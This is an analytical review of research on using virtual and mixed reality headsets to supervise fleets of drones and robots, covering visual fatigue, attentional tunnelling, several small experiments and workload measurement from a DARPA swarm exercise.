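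Biener and colleagues cite an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which 27 people worked for eight hours in a virtual office and in a real one. People had more difficulty focusing in the virtual office, although eye strain did not differ significantly. The difficulty focusing fits the mismatch explanation, but blurred text could also cause it. *Strategies to manage human factors in mixed reality helicopter pilot training* (2025), a literature review, notes that headsets that adjust their focus to the wearer's gaze may reduce visual fatigue, but that added features can make a headset heavier.

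### Text that is hard to read

A supervisor reads battery levels, error messages and instructions all day. In *Resolution deficits drive simulator sickness and compromise reading performance in virtual environments*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much blur matters by having 16 people read short sentences in English and Chinese at four levels of sharpness on a Varjo XR-4, an expensive recent headset. They measured the sharpness of the image reaching the eye, after losses in the lenses and software, using the logMAR scale from eye tests, where 0 is normal vision. At a level of *x*, the smallest visible detail is 10^*x* times larger than normal.

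They then fitted curves to the median results in virtual reality. For sickness, the curve was

*sickness score = 9.75 × e^(3.01x)*

The table gives the values of the fitted curves at the four levels. Letter height is the height of a lower-case "x" at the smallest size people could read at close to full speed. It is measured as an angle at the eye, in sixtieths of a degree.

| Sharpness (logMAR) | Smallest visible detail | Sickness score | Letter height, English text |
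|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | 10 | 13 |
| 0.22 | 1.7 times normal | 19 | 15 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 times normal | 33 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 4 times normal | 59 | 32 |

Letters have to be about two and a half times as tall at the blurriest level as at the sharpest, so the same text takes up about six times the area. The supervisor would then have to hide most of her read-outs or spread them over a much wider space. Reading would probably also cause some of the fatigue that people blame on motion.

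The curves are based on four resolution levels and sessions of about two minutes, so they can't predict how someone feels after four hours. Wang and colleagues call resolution a primary driver of sickness, but they varied nothing else, so they couldn't rank it against other causes. Even at the highest resolution tested, people read less well than with the naked eye.

Some mixed reality headsets film the room and show it on their screens, a technique called passthrough. Wang and colleagues found higher total sickness scores with passthrough than in virtual reality at three of the four sharpness levels they tested. They chose the blurriest level, 0.60, partly because it is about the median sharpness reported for the passthrough cameras of several consumer headsets. The cameras may not explain the whole difference, because people in the passthrough condition were reading from a phone, and some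 found its small screen tiring.

### Weight, heat and a narrow view

A headset's weight sits in front of the neck, so the neck muscles must work to hold the head up. Leaning forward moves the weight further out. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), an analysis of YouTube videos, found that users noticed the weight more when they leaned forward to work than when they leaned back to watch something. In the week-long experiment, 11 of the 16 participants were unhappy with the headset's comfort or wanted it improved, mainly because of its weight and its pressure on the face.

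A headset also traps heat by blocking airflow over the face. Evidence about heat is mostly anecdotal. *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild* (Biener, Winston and colleagues, 2025) examined 78 Reddit posts and comments from people who had worked at least 40 hours in an Apple Vision Pro, a mixed reality headset released in 2024. Three of these users mentioned discomfort from heat and weight.

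A narrow field of view makes the headset's weight more of a problem because the wearer has to turn her head more. People can see about 200 degrees horizontally without moving their eyes or head. Suppose a headset shows 100 degrees, and each of the supervisor's six panels is 47 degrees wide, like the virtual screen in the 2022 experiment. She can see only two whole panels at once and has to turn her head to check the others. Two participants in that experiment said they had to move their heads more because of the poor peripheral view. Three Vision Pro users interviewed in 2025 took off the light seal around the display because their view felt wider without it.

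### Tired arms

Pointing in mid-air is tiring because nothing supports the arm. In *User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces for Primitive Manipulation Tasks* (Aoki and Itadera, 2026), 23 people operated a robot arm in three-minute trials, using either a hand-held virtual reality controller or a 3D mouse, a small device that stays on the desk. They rated the controller as more physically demanding in both tasks they tried.

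In the first task, pushing buttons, people were more successful with the controller than with the mouse, but total NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly because the controller's greater physical demand offset the mouse's greater frustration. In the second task, turning knobs, people did better with the mouse and rated their total load lower.

A supervisor who only sets an occasional waypoint does less arm work than someone driving a robot arm continuously, and she can use a keyboard and mouse while wearing a headset. All ten Vision Pro users interviewed in 2025 used a physical keyboard, and nine also used a mouse or trackpad. Better software can also reduce arm work. In a study of 16 people arranging virtual windows in a Vision Pro, *DuoZone* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that using zones that snapped windows into place was faster and took less effort than arranging them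 by hand.

### Losing touch with the room

In virtual reality the supervisor can't see a colleague approaching or notice that people at the next desk have gone quiet. Nine participants in the 2022 experiment liked this isolation because it helped them concentrate. Three found it a bit scary not to see whether anyone was there, and one tried to guess what was happening around him when he had no music on. Concentration helps with office work, but a fire service supervisor may learn about a change in the wind by overhearing a conversation across the room.

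Video passthrough restores some of wearers' contact with their surroundings, but Santoso, Wang and colleagues found that it increased mental and physical demand when 159 students in 24 groups did an assembly task and held a discussion. Two of the ten Vision Pro users interviewed in 2025 thought passthrough was not yet good enough, especially for reading things in the room.

Colleagues also lose contact with the supervisor, because the headset hides her face. The Vision Pro shows an image of the wearer's eyes on its front. One user thought this was the main reason his family accepted the headset, while another said bystanders found it unnatural. The image doesn't show colleagues what the wearer is looking at, which they could see on a wall of monitors. A second screen that mirrors her view could show them.

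Only one of the ten said he felt isolated, and he didn't mind. But these people mostly chose when to wear the headset and could use passthrough when they had company. A supervisor who must wear one while colleagues rely on her has less choice.

### Overlays that capture attention

Fighter and airline pilots often use head-up displays, which project flight data onto a transparent screen between the pilot and the windscreen. Pilots can read their speed without looking down or refocusing. But a pilot can concentrate on the symbols and miss something behind them, even though both are in the same line of sight. Researchers call this attentional tunnelling.

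*Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) recounts an early NASA simulation in which an aircraft unexpectedly moved onto the runway. Pilots with a head-up display took longer to respond than pilots using ordinary instruments, and two of the eight did not notice the aircraft. The experiment shows that such misses happen, but with only eight pilots, the true proportion could plausibly lie anywhere from 3 to 65 per cent.

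Larger reviews are more favourable to overlays. *Allocation of Attention with Head-Up Displays*, a 1998 report by Wickens and Ververs, describes repeated findings that pilots keep to their flight path and detect expected events better with head-up displays. In *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000) combined all the studies they could find that showed the same information head-up and head-down. Pilots performed better with head-up displays on most tasks. They were worse at keeping to a path during cruise and at detecting events on final approach, the latter only when the events were entirely unexpected.

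*Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay versus Separate Displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) combined 82 effects from 17 studies, including some on head-mounted displays. When people had to combine displayed information with what they saw in the world, overlays made them faster and no less accurate. When they had to concentrate on one source, they were more accurate with separate displays. Both results match the proximity compatibility principle.

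The type of overlay also matters. Fadden and colleagues found that conformal graphics, which line up with the things they describe, like an outline drawn around the real runway, worked better than graphics that don't. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* describes an exception, the "tunnel in the sky", which draws the planned route as a series of frames to fly through. It seems to make pilots miss more. The tunnel is compelling, and it doesn't correspond to anything in the outside world. A corridor showing drone 4's flight home could likewise keep the supervisor from noticing smoke beside it.

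Similar misses have occurred with newer augmented reality. *Monocular Presentation Attenuates Change Blindness During the Use of Augmented Reality* cites a surgical training experiment in which people missed critical events more often when the system overlaid information on the image of the body.

People also miss unexpected events on ordinary screens. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, 171 people monitored security camera footage, and 66 per cent failed to report an unexpected event. Among experienced operators, 61 per cent missed the event even when it was relevant to their task, so training doesn't guarantee that operators will notice. A fair test of a headset has to count the unexpected events missed with the headset and with ordinary screens, because a test with only expected alarms would measure the benefits of an overlay but not its main risk.

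### Long sessions with newer headsets

The best evidence on long use of a newer headset comes from Biener and colleagues' 2025 interviews with ten Vision Pro users. All had used the headset regularly for at least six months. Four wore it for at least five hours every day, and another wore it for eight hours a day, three days a week. Six had gotten used to its weight and discomfort, but one still got a headache if he wore it for more than an hour. Eight thought it made them more productive, mainly because they had more room for windows and fewer distractions.

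Biener and colleagues conclude that the benefits can already outweigh the drawbacks, unlike in their 2022 experiment. Their interviews support this for people who like the device. The participants came from online communities for Vision Pro users, so people who had given up on it were unlikely to take part. The interviews also collected opinions rather than repeated measurements, and the participants used extra screen space that the 2022 experiment did not provide. The change in results may therefore be due as much to who took part and how they used the headset as to better hardware.

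Users still report symptoms in short tests of newer headsets. *Apple Vision Pro* (2026), a review of research on the headset, describes a radiology pilot in which 3 of 25 participants reported eye strain after sessions averaging 14 minutes. In *Feasibility of Using the Apple Vision Pro for Diagnostic Radiology*, which apparently reports the same pilot, 84 per cent of participants gave image resolution one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale, but only 68 per cent rated ergonomics that highly.

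Sharper screens, better cameras and shorter delays seem to reduce eye strain and sickness. *Comparing Pass-Through Quality of Mixed Reality Devices* (2025) had people read and solve puzzles through the cameras of three headsets. The average sickness score was 19.4 with the Varjo XR-3 (the oldest), 12.7 with the Quest 3 and 9.7 with the Vision Pro. Task load was also highest with the XR-3 and lowest with the Vision Pro. These tests don't show what happens over a full day. Lighter headsets and wider views are also possible, but the extra parts that improve the picture make both harder to achieve.

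Designers can avoid the conflict between a moving view and a still body by keeping the viewpoint still, but no screen can remove it when the view moves. Better cameras can show the supervisor her colleagues, but the display around her still draws her attention away from them, and a sharper overlay could draw even more of it.

### What this means for a shift

A supervisor can't take a break whenever her eyes get tired. In the 2022 experiment, people took about as many breaks in the headset as at the desk, but the headset breaks were almost three minutes longer on average. With a neglect time of 90 seconds, even a desk break is too long to leave six drones unattended. Someone has to take over, and for longer when the supervisor uses a headset.

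Fatigue may also affect whether the operator notices problems. Biener and colleagues cite a test by Shen and colleagues, who measured reactions six times during an eight-hour day and found more lapses of attention in a virtual office than in a real one. But Biener and colleagues also cite a four-hour warehouse trial in which people using augmented reality picked orders more efficiently without more overall strain, although some had more eye discomfort. Overlaying simple instructions on a physical job requires less from a display than supervising six drones does.

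One compromise is to keep watch on monitors and use a headset only for problems where depth matters, such as two drones converging above the ridge. All 16 participants in the week-long experiment could imagine working in virtual reality for limited periods. But if putting on the headset added 20 seconds to every 15-second intervention, the supervisor's fan-out would fall from 7 to 3.6 (90 / 35 + 1), even with no waiting. She would do better to save the headset for the occasional long problem and have a colleague watch the other drones while she wears it.

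## Experiments comparing immersive and flat displays for supervising several vehicles

Roldán and colleagues compared a virtual reality headset with a flat display for supervising two drones that looked for fires, dropped water on them and followed an intruder. They reported less cognitive load and better awareness with the headset.

### Watching two drones in Madrid

The drones had flown these missions in Luxembourg in 2016, in a room of about 5 by 7 metres. A year later in Madrid, 24 people watched replays built from the stored flight data. Most were undergraduates, and the oldest was 34. Each person watched one mission on a flat display and another in an HTC Vive, a consumer headset. Half began with the headset. They could not command the drones, so they only had to watch and remember.

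The flat display showed both drones on a map but gave the battery level, altitude, speed and task of only one drone at a time. Participants clicked a button to choose which one. The headset put participants inside a life-size copy of the room, where a small screen attached to each drone showed its battery level and task and always faced the participant. Participants could walk a few steps, jump to another spot using the hand controllers, or watch from a raised platform.

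A second version of each display added predictions about which drone mattered most and which was at risk. These came from neural networks that Roldán and colleagues had trained on one operator's judgements. On the flat display, the software selected which drone's details to show and put an alert on the map when the risk was high. In the headset, a spotlight followed the more important drone, and smoke surrounded a drone in danger. Twelve people used each version.

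| Version | Load (NASA-TLX) | Awareness (SAGAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 853 | 14.9 |
| Flat, with predictions | 915 | 14.3 |
| Headset | 638 | 16.3 |
| Headset, with predictions | 740 | 16.5 |

The load scores are useful mainly for comparison with each other, because they are not on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The awareness test had 20 questions, ten at each of two stops.

With the prediction and no-prediction versions combined, average load was 884 for the flat display and 689 for the headset, which is 22 per cent lower. Average awareness was 14.6 with the flat display and 16.4 with the headset. Both differences were significant (p = 0.0225 for load and p = 0.042 for awareness). But when Roldán and colleagues compared all four versions separately, neither overall load (p = 0.106) nor awareness (p = 0.23) differed significantly.

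### How firm the result is

The combined test only compares the headset with the flat display, and it has 24 ratings for each. The four-way test has 12 ratings per version and also checks for effects of the predictions, so the displays have to differ more for the result to be significant. Roldán and colleagues planned the experiment with the combined comparison in mind, and relying on it is reasonable.

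The size of the effect is very uncertain, though. With two groups, dividing the difference between the averages by the square root of the test statistic *F* gives the standard error. For load, *F* was 5.58, so

*standard error = 195 / √5.58 = 83 points*

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 29 to 361 points, about two standard errors either side of 195, so the headset may have lowered load by anything from 3 to 41 per cent. The same calculation for awareness gives a gain of 0.1 to 3.4 questions, if each question was worth one point.

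Roldán and colleagues put the statistical power of the combined comparison at 30 per cent. An experiment with that power misses a real effect of the expected size seven times out of ten. When the result is significant, the estimated effect tends to be too large, because only unusually large differences reach significance. If the headset really lowered load by 14 per cent, about three in ten experiments of this size, with scores this spread out, would find a significant difference, and the average reduction in those experiments would be about 25 per cent. The observed 22 per cent reduction could easily have come from a much smaller real effect.

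The analysis probably made any benefit from the headset harder to detect. The published p-values match a test that treats the 48 ratings as coming from 48 people, but 24 people each gave two. Comparing each person's two ratings would have removed the noise from people who rate every task as hard, and might have given a clearer result.

The comparisons of single versions are weaker. Load was significantly lower with the headset without predictions than with either flat version (p = 0.018 and 0.024), but each test included only six people who had used both displays. Roldán and colleagues ran four such tests on load. A common correction for running several tests would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, and neither result meets the resulting threshold of 0.0125.

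Ratings of mental, physical and time demand did not differ significantly between the headset and the flat display. Participants rated the headset better for effort (p = 0.038), their own performance (p = 0.0085) and frustration (p = 0.0055), but only frustration meets the threshold of 0.0083 after correcting for six dimensions. Mental demand may still have fallen by an amount too small for this experiment to detect. The best-supported finding is that participants found the headset less frustrating, which doesn't show that they needed less attention to follow the drones.

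Participants rated both displays only after using both, which encourages people to mark down the one they liked less. Their written comments suggest a strong preference for the headset versions. All 14 comments on the flat versions were negative, while 15 of the 25 on the headset versions were positive, including two that called them fun. Some of the improvement in the ratings may therefore reflect enjoyment.

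According to the paper's abstract, virtual reality improves awareness "without increasing the workload of operators", but according to its conclusions, virtual reality reduces workload. The abstract's claim is safer because the confidence interval is wide and mental demand did not clearly change.

### What changed along with the display

Participants using the headset could see both drones' battery levels and tasks by looking around, while people using the flat display had to click back and forth. Two people complained about having to select a drone. A flat map with a label beside each drone, which nobody tested, would have removed that need.

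The flat display with predictions provides a partial test of whether clicking was the main problem, because its software selected the drone for the participant. If clicking had been the main problem, this version's results should have been closer to the headset's. Instead, its averages were slightly worse than the ordinary flat display's on both load and awareness. The test is only partial because this version still showed one drone's details at a time and added risk information that participants had to learn to interpret. Three participants complained about the amount of information, and another three found some variables hard to understand.

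The way the experimenters ran SAGAT may have magnified the difference in access between the displays. The stops should come without warning, but participants got ten seconds' notice of each one. Someone in the headset could use that time to look at both labels, while someone at the monitor had to click through the same facts. Part of the awareness score therefore measures how much a person can collect in ten seconds. A display that helps with this is useful, but the measure differs from what a supervisor already knows when drone 4's battery runs low without warning.

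The questions also suited the headset. Half of them, repeated at every stop, were about where the drones were, how they had moved, where they would go next and what they were doing. Others were about how far a drone was from the fire or the water. The headset showed all this in three dimensions, while the flat map showed height only as a number in a side panel.

The small room also helped. Two drones 3 and 4 metres away differ in stereo angle by 0.063 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 0.005 radians, or 0.3 degrees. That advantage would mostly disappear in a life-size copy of the hillside, where the angle was only 0.0008 degrees.

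The headset also had two features that the monitor lacked. It played the sound of each drone's rotors, which was louder when the drone was closer and could reveal a drone outside the wearer's view, and its controllers vibrated to encourage people to move around. The rotor sounds may have helped, but a pair of loudspeakers could do the same for a monitor. The experiment can't separate the benefit of surrounding people with the scene from the benefits of the labels, the sound and the third dimension.

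Adding predictions raised average load on both displays, though not significantly. Roldán and colleagues thought operators probably needed training to read the new cues. A simpler possible reason is that someone watching two drones has little need for a spotlight to show where to look. With six drones over a hillside, such a cue would save more searching, but a wrong cue would also do more harm. The networks put a drone on the wrong side of the display's thresholds in about 8 per cent of cases.

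### Better spatial knowledge at a price

An earlier experiment reached a less favourable conclusion about load. In *Immersive displays for building spatial knowledge in multi-UAV operations*, Ruiz, Viguria and colleagues (2015) had people supervise several simulated drones and tested their spatial knowledge. The displays differed in field of regard, the range of directions in which a viewer can look and still see the scene. The experiment concerned settings where an operator has to know where the drones are relative to one another and to obstacles such as mountains, which is similar to the supervisor's problem with the ridge.

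Roldán and colleagues write that virtual reality glasses improved spatial knowledge in the 2015 experiment but increased workload. They wanted their own experiment to go further and reach "quantitative and significant conclusions", so the earlier finding deserves no more confidence than theirs. Both experiments found that a headset can help people learn where drones are, but their results differ on how much effort this takes. Hardware may explain part of the difference, since the 2015 experiment came before the HTC Vive went on sale.

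### Five vessels on three displays

Gregor's master's thesis at York University in Toronto, *Exploring the Impact of Immersion on Situational Awareness and Trust* (2023), kept the information much closer to equal across displays. In it, 39 people monitored a simulated container ship as it steered itself through Arctic ice, accompanied by three small uncrewed boats and a drone. Each person used a large television, a curved projection screen and a Quest 2 headset, in varying order. Each run took about eight minutes.

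All three displays had the same seven cameras, with the same resolution and 90-degree field of view, and the same console with a map of the vessels, their planned routes and known ice. The displays differed mainly in how people looked around. People turned the camera with keys when using the television, with a joystick when using the curved screen, and by moving their heads when using the headset. The camera pictures had no stereo depth, even in the headset, so the comparison came close to isolating the effect of surrounding the viewer with the scene.

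Load was lowest with the television and highest with the curved screen, though the differences were small. An overall test found a significant effect of the display. A follow-up test based on ranks found significantly lower load with the television than with either of the other displays, but one based on averages found no significant difference between any two displays. The evidence for higher load with the other two displays than with the television is therefore modest, but the results show no sign of the reduction in load that participants reported in Madrid.

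Awareness did not clearly differ between the displays. Three times per run, a recorded voice and a written message prompted the participant to accept a SPAM question, which they answered while the simulation kept running. Average accuracy was highest with the curved screen, but neither accuracy nor answering speed differed significantly across all 39 participants. Gregor also analysed several subgroups, such as people who played video games, and found isolated advantages for the curved screen, but with so many measures and subgroups, a few such results would occur by chance.

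Gregor's null result doesn't rule out a gain in awareness as large as the one in Madrid. Each person answered only three awareness questions per display, for a total of 117 answers per display. In Madrid, people answered about 1.7 more questions out of 20 correctly with the headset, a gain of 9 percentage points. If people get about half the questions right, comparing 117 answers with another 117 has roughly a three in ten chance of detecting a difference of that size. Gregor's questions were also hard for novices, since nine people got all three wrong with at least one display.

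The clearest difference was that people took more than twice as long to accept a question in the headset as with the other displays. People with gaming experience were also slower to accept. Researchers who use SPAM sometimes treat this delay as a sign of load, reasoning that a busy person takes longer to become free. Here it also reflects the controls. People clicked with a mouse at the television and the curved screen, but in the headset they pointed a hand controller at a console they might have turned away from. Gregor suggests a console that follows the wearer's gaze might be quicker, although a moving button is harder to hit.

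Participants got faster with practice, and by the third question those who played games were only about half a second slower in the headset than at the curved screen. For the fire service supervisor, that difference is trivial compared with a 15-second intervention.

People switched between the vessels' cameras about as often with the headset as with the other two displays, because the headset showed the surroundings of one camera at a time and hid the other six.

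Sickness was lowest with the television, higher with the curved screen and highest with the headset, but the differences were small after eight minutes. People who felt sicker also took longer to answer questions, but only in the headset. This link is a reason to test awareness after an hour or more in a headset as well as in the first few minutes, although it doesn't prove that sickness slowed people down.

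Gregor also asked how far people trusted the vessels to steer safely. Trust tended to be highest with the television. People who reported more load also reported less trust when using the headset or curved screen, but it is unknown whether load reduced trust or low trust increased load. Less trusting supervisors may manage fewer vessels, but they may also catch more mistakes. Gregor considered moderate trust appropriate because the simulated ships could hit ice.

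In a smaller experiment described in the thesis, Fabris and colleagues had 11 people operate a simulated ground vehicle from a monitor, with and without an augmented reality headset. The outcome was similar, and SAGAT scores hardly differed between the two conditions. Participants operated only one vehicle, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising several.

### HORUS and the missing flat display

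*HORUS* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2025) tested a mixed reality interface with two real wheeled robots. Through a Quest 3 headset, the operator sees a sandtable map that the robots build with their laser scanners as they explore. Picking a robot on the map opens a panel with its battery level, speed and task. The operator can give the robot a destination, set points along its route or draw a path, and show its camera picture in a window above it. Laser readings turn red when a robot gets within half a metre of an obstacle.

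Twenty people searched a corridor and its side rooms for five printed markers, ten with this interface and ten without it. The comparison group wore the same headset but saw a large picture from one robot's camera at a time and drove that robot with joysticks. They had no map and couldn't send a robot to a destination. The experiment compares two headset interfaces, so it doesn't show whether either is better than a monitor.

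| Average | Map and destinations | Driving only |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 8 min 42 s | 11 min 17 s |
| Overall load (1 to 5) | 2.43 | 2.48 |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Time demand (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 82.3 | 68.5 |

People with the map finished 23 per cent sooner. They sent the robots to different areas at the same time, while the other group mostly drove the robots one after the other. Fan-out explains this without reference to the display. A robot that moves only while someone holds the joystick has a neglect time of zero, so fan-out is 0 / IT + 1 = 1. A robot that can drive itself to a destination leaves its operator free to direct the second one. Giving the same commands on an ordinary map would probably have saved much of that time.

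Overall load was nearly equal because lower frustration and time demand offset higher mental demand. With ten people per group and widely varying ratings, the 0.6 difference in mental demand could easily be due to chance. A real difference would also be plausible, since planning for two robots takes more thought than steering one. People with the map also had more to learn, and their training took 18 minutes instead of 7. They finished the search faster with about the same total load, which is a good result for the interface as a whole.

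Some of the figures that Adekoya and colleagues published are inconsistent. They report a significant difference in frustration (p = 0.04), but their averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.09. They report a standard deviation of 2.38 for ratings of performance, but ten ratings between 1 and 5 with an average of 2.9 can't have a standard deviation much above 2. The comparison group's answers to the ten usability questions give a score of about 56, not the reported 68.5. The difference in finishing times is large enough that small errors like these wouldn't eliminate it, but the finding about frustration is doubtful.

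Neither group had more than minimal sickness. The map stayed still in front of the wearer, and the mission lasted about ten minutes. Adekoya and colleagues concluded that both interfaces were comfortable for extended use, but the sessions were too short to support that conclusion. They did not test awareness.

The table puts the experiments with several vehicles side by side.

| Experiment | Systems | Task | Immersive display and comparison | Load | Awareness and performance |
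|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz and colleagues | Several simulated drones | Supervise a flight | Virtual reality glasses against displays with a different field of regard | Higher with the glasses | Better spatial knowledge with the glasses |
| Roldán and colleagues | 2 drones | Watch replays | Headset against monitor | Lower in the headset, mainly in frustration | Better SAGAT scores in the headset, no task performance to measure |
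| Gregor | 5 simulated vessels | Monitor and answer questions | Headset and curved screen against television | Slightly lower with the television | No clear difference in accuracy, slower acceptance of questions in the headset |
| Adekoya and colleagues | 2 wheeled robots | Search for markers | Headset with map against headset without map | Nearly equal | Faster search with the map, no test of awareness |

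### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ most in what information each display offered. In Madrid the headset showed more at a glance than the monitor did, and participants preferred it. In Toronto the two displays showed almost the same information, and the headset's advantage disappeared. Two experiments can't establish that the advantage depends on the extra information, but an invented example shows how easily an effect of information can be mistaken for an effect of equipment. Suppose these are average load scores from a test of both displays with both amounts of information.

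| | One drone's details at a time | Every drone's details at once |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 60 | 50 |
| Headset | 62 | 52 |

The fuller information lowers workload by 10 points, and the headset raises it by 2. An experimenter who tested only the sparser monitor and the fuller headset would see workload drop from 60 to 52 and wrongly attribute the 8-point drop to the headset. The fire service would do better to redesign its monitors to show the fuller information.

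Bolton, Allison and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation Into How an Integrated User Interface and Virtual Reality Affects*, planned an experiment that could separate the effect of an immersive display from the effect of combining information in one interface. A submarine operator identifies and tracks ships and aircraft, a different job from supervising robots but with similar demands on attention. The operator uses either camera pictures alone or camera pictures combined with data on radar and other signals, shown either on a pair of monitors or on four surrounding walls. Fifty-two novices were to complete a 20-minute scenario in all four conditions. The paper was written before data collection and contains no results.

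The plan is to project onto walls, which avoids the weight, heat and isolation of a headset, so a good result would not carry over to headsets. Bolton and colleagues would take accuracy and speed from the simulator's records, which is a strength. But their awareness questionnaire, which they describe as following SAGAT, consists mostly of self-ratings from 1 to 6, so it has the same weakness as SART.

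The experiments also differed in how much participants had to use the controls. Participants in Madrid gave no commands, so slow controls could not have hurt the headset's results. Gregor's participants only had to accept and answer questions, but even so, pointing a hand controller slowed them down. Adekoya and colleagues had people command real robots, but both groups used hand controllers. Slower commands could cancel the benefit of noticing problems sooner, but none of these experiments measured how long it takes to send a drone home with a headset and with a mouse and keyboard.

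Short sessions favour the headset in another way. The stops in Madrid came within the first few minutes of a mission, and no run in the other two experiments with known lengths lasted much longer than ten minutes, so discomfort from wearing the headset had little time to build up. A new device is also most interesting in the first few minutes. A headset that lowers load in a brief trial could therefore raise it over a shift.

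The experiments also differed in viewpoint. Participants in Madrid stood inside a small room, Gregor's participants looked out from ships, and only those in the HORUS experiment had a sandtable. None compared a sandtable with a flat map of the same area, which would be the most useful comparison for a supervisor deciding between a headset and a second monitor.

The fleets were also small. Butters and colleagues note in *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision* that the Madrid experiment covered no more than three robots. Someone watching two drones can check both every few seconds on almost any display. The load from queues, forgotten vehicles and hidden panels appears only when there are more systems than a person can glance at in turn. None of these experiments varied the number of vehicles, so they can't show whether an immersive display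 raises fan-out or only makes an easy job more pleasant.

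## Immersive displays with fleets of five to a hundred robots

In 2017 DARPA, the US defence research agency, began OFFSET, a programme to let one person direct up to 250 flying and ground robots across eight city blocks. CCAST, one of the two teams that built complete systems for it, gave the operator a virtual reality headset. FleetScape, a research system from 2026, shows 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones on a mixed reality sandtable. Both come closer to the load of supervising a large fleet than the experiments with two to five vehicles did, but neither compared its display with a flat one.

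### Directing a swarm from a sandtable

CCAST's robots were small quadcopters and wheeled rovers that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. They searched military training towns for printed codes that stood for clues, civilians, hostile people and explosives. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes the headset interface built for the commander, who worked nearby but could not see the search. The headset showed a sandtable, a 3D model of the town, with the robots and their discoveries at their reported positions. The commander used the left hand controller to move, turn and rescale the model, and the right one to select things in it. Walker and colleagues chose a 3D model because overhead maps show the walls and upper floors of buildings poorly.

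The commander mostly gave orders to groups of robots. In CCAST, a tactic is a job such as surveying or surrounding a building. The software treated all the robots that shared a tactic as one group, marked the space they occupied, and gave the commander a single handle for redirecting them. The commander could click on a building and request a survey, and the software then picked five drones, one with a downward camera for the roof and four with forward cameras for the walls.

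A typical mission plan, written beforehand, divided the town into regions, and one signal from the commander sent out all the robots assigned to a region. In Uncrewed Systems' *Helping operators track bigger swarms*, Julie Adams, who studied the commanders' workload, compared this to selecting a play and making minor adjustments. She pointed out that one person can't drive that many vehicles individually.

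To reduce clutter, the commander could show or hide whole classes of objects, including buildings, obstacles, robots and the mission plan. The software also filtered discoveries by importance. It showed hostile people at any distance and civilians only when the commander's viewpoint was close, and it did not show navigation hints at all.

Other features were less useful in the field. The commander could save viewpoints and return to them from a menu, but gliding to the new viewpoint could cause unease, and after an instant jump the commander needed time to get their bearings. Sounds announced new discoveries and failed tactics. They helped when discoveries were rare but were distracting when there were many. Commanders also had to talk to colleagues in rooms with poor acoustics, so they often ignored the sounds.

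The first version of the interface placed the sandtable in a virtual control room with large text screens on its walls. The text had to be very big to be legible, and a screen could be behind the commander. Walker and colleagues replaced these screens with small readouts that moved with the commander's head and body.

### Estimating the commanders' workload

CCAST's final exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports data from two commanders over 12 shifts. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week, so the results don't show how a newly trained operator would cope.

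About every ten minutes, the experimenter asked the commander to rate their workload. Sensors also recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. An algorithm used these recordings to estimate workload every five seconds, dividing it into cognitive, auditory, speech, physical and visual components. Adams and colleagues estimated all but the visual component with neural networks from an earlier laboratory study, in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft.

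They could not measure the visual component, because the headset had no eye tracker and they couldn't fit a separate one under it. Instead they used the average visual load in a computer model of the laboratory task. They did the same for speech in shifts without usable recordings. The overall score is

*workload = 100 × (measured components + missing components) / 70.4*

where 70.4 is the highest total in the model. A score of 60 or more counts as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

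Suppose the measured components add up to 27 and the model supplies 10 for the missing visual component. The score is 100 × 37 / 70.4 = 53, which is in the normal range. If the commander's visual load was actually 16, the score should have been 61, which is overload. A cluttered or blurred display would mainly raise visual load, so the estimates can't show how much load the headset's display caused. One commander considered vision the largest contributor to their workload, giving it 35 per cent of the total weight.

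Some of the measured components were also unreliable. The noise meter kept failing, and about 78 per cent of its readings were unusable even in the five shifts with some good ones. Adams and colleagues replaced the unusable readings with random values that had a similar average and spread. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which can look like physical work. At one point the algorithm put a commander's overall workload at 61, while the commander rated it at 39. It put their physical load at 63, although they were not active enough to explain that score. The method could therefore miss visual overload and mistake stress for workload.

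### How 3 per cent can be frequent

Adams and colleagues report overload in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 usable estimates, but write that the commanders' estimated workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". The exact share is 3.1 per cent, or 377 estimates, as the published figure was calculated by dividing by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. At five seconds each, these 377 estimates add up to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. But the overload peaks occurred in 8 of the 12 shifts, and some periods were much worse than the average.

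| Period | Usable estimates | In overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |
| Visitors' day, first 35 minutes | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
| Visitors' day, after that | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
| Shift with repeated radio failures | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |
| Shift with 26 simulated robots | 761 | 72 | 9.5% |

On the day DARPA's guests visited, the team tried to keep as many of its 91 physical robots moving as possible. When drones blocked each other's paths above the launch area, a commander would normally wait for them to clear the blockage themselves, but this time the commander intervened early to get the swarm moving. Walker and colleagues describe earlier research on what they call neglect benevolence, in which a swarm performs better if its operator leaves it alone for a while, because a new command can disrupt robots that are still adjusting to the last one. Fan-out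 calculations omit this benefit because they treat neglect only as something a robot tolerates.

Workload did not simply rise with the number of robots. The shift with the highest share of overload had only 26 robots, all simulated. The longest continuous overload, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came during the radio failures, when the team had switched to 30 simulated robots and the commander was struggling to get commands through. A few minutes earlier, at another peak, the experimenter was distracted and missed a planned workload rating. Such peaks can easily fall between ratings taken every ten minutes.

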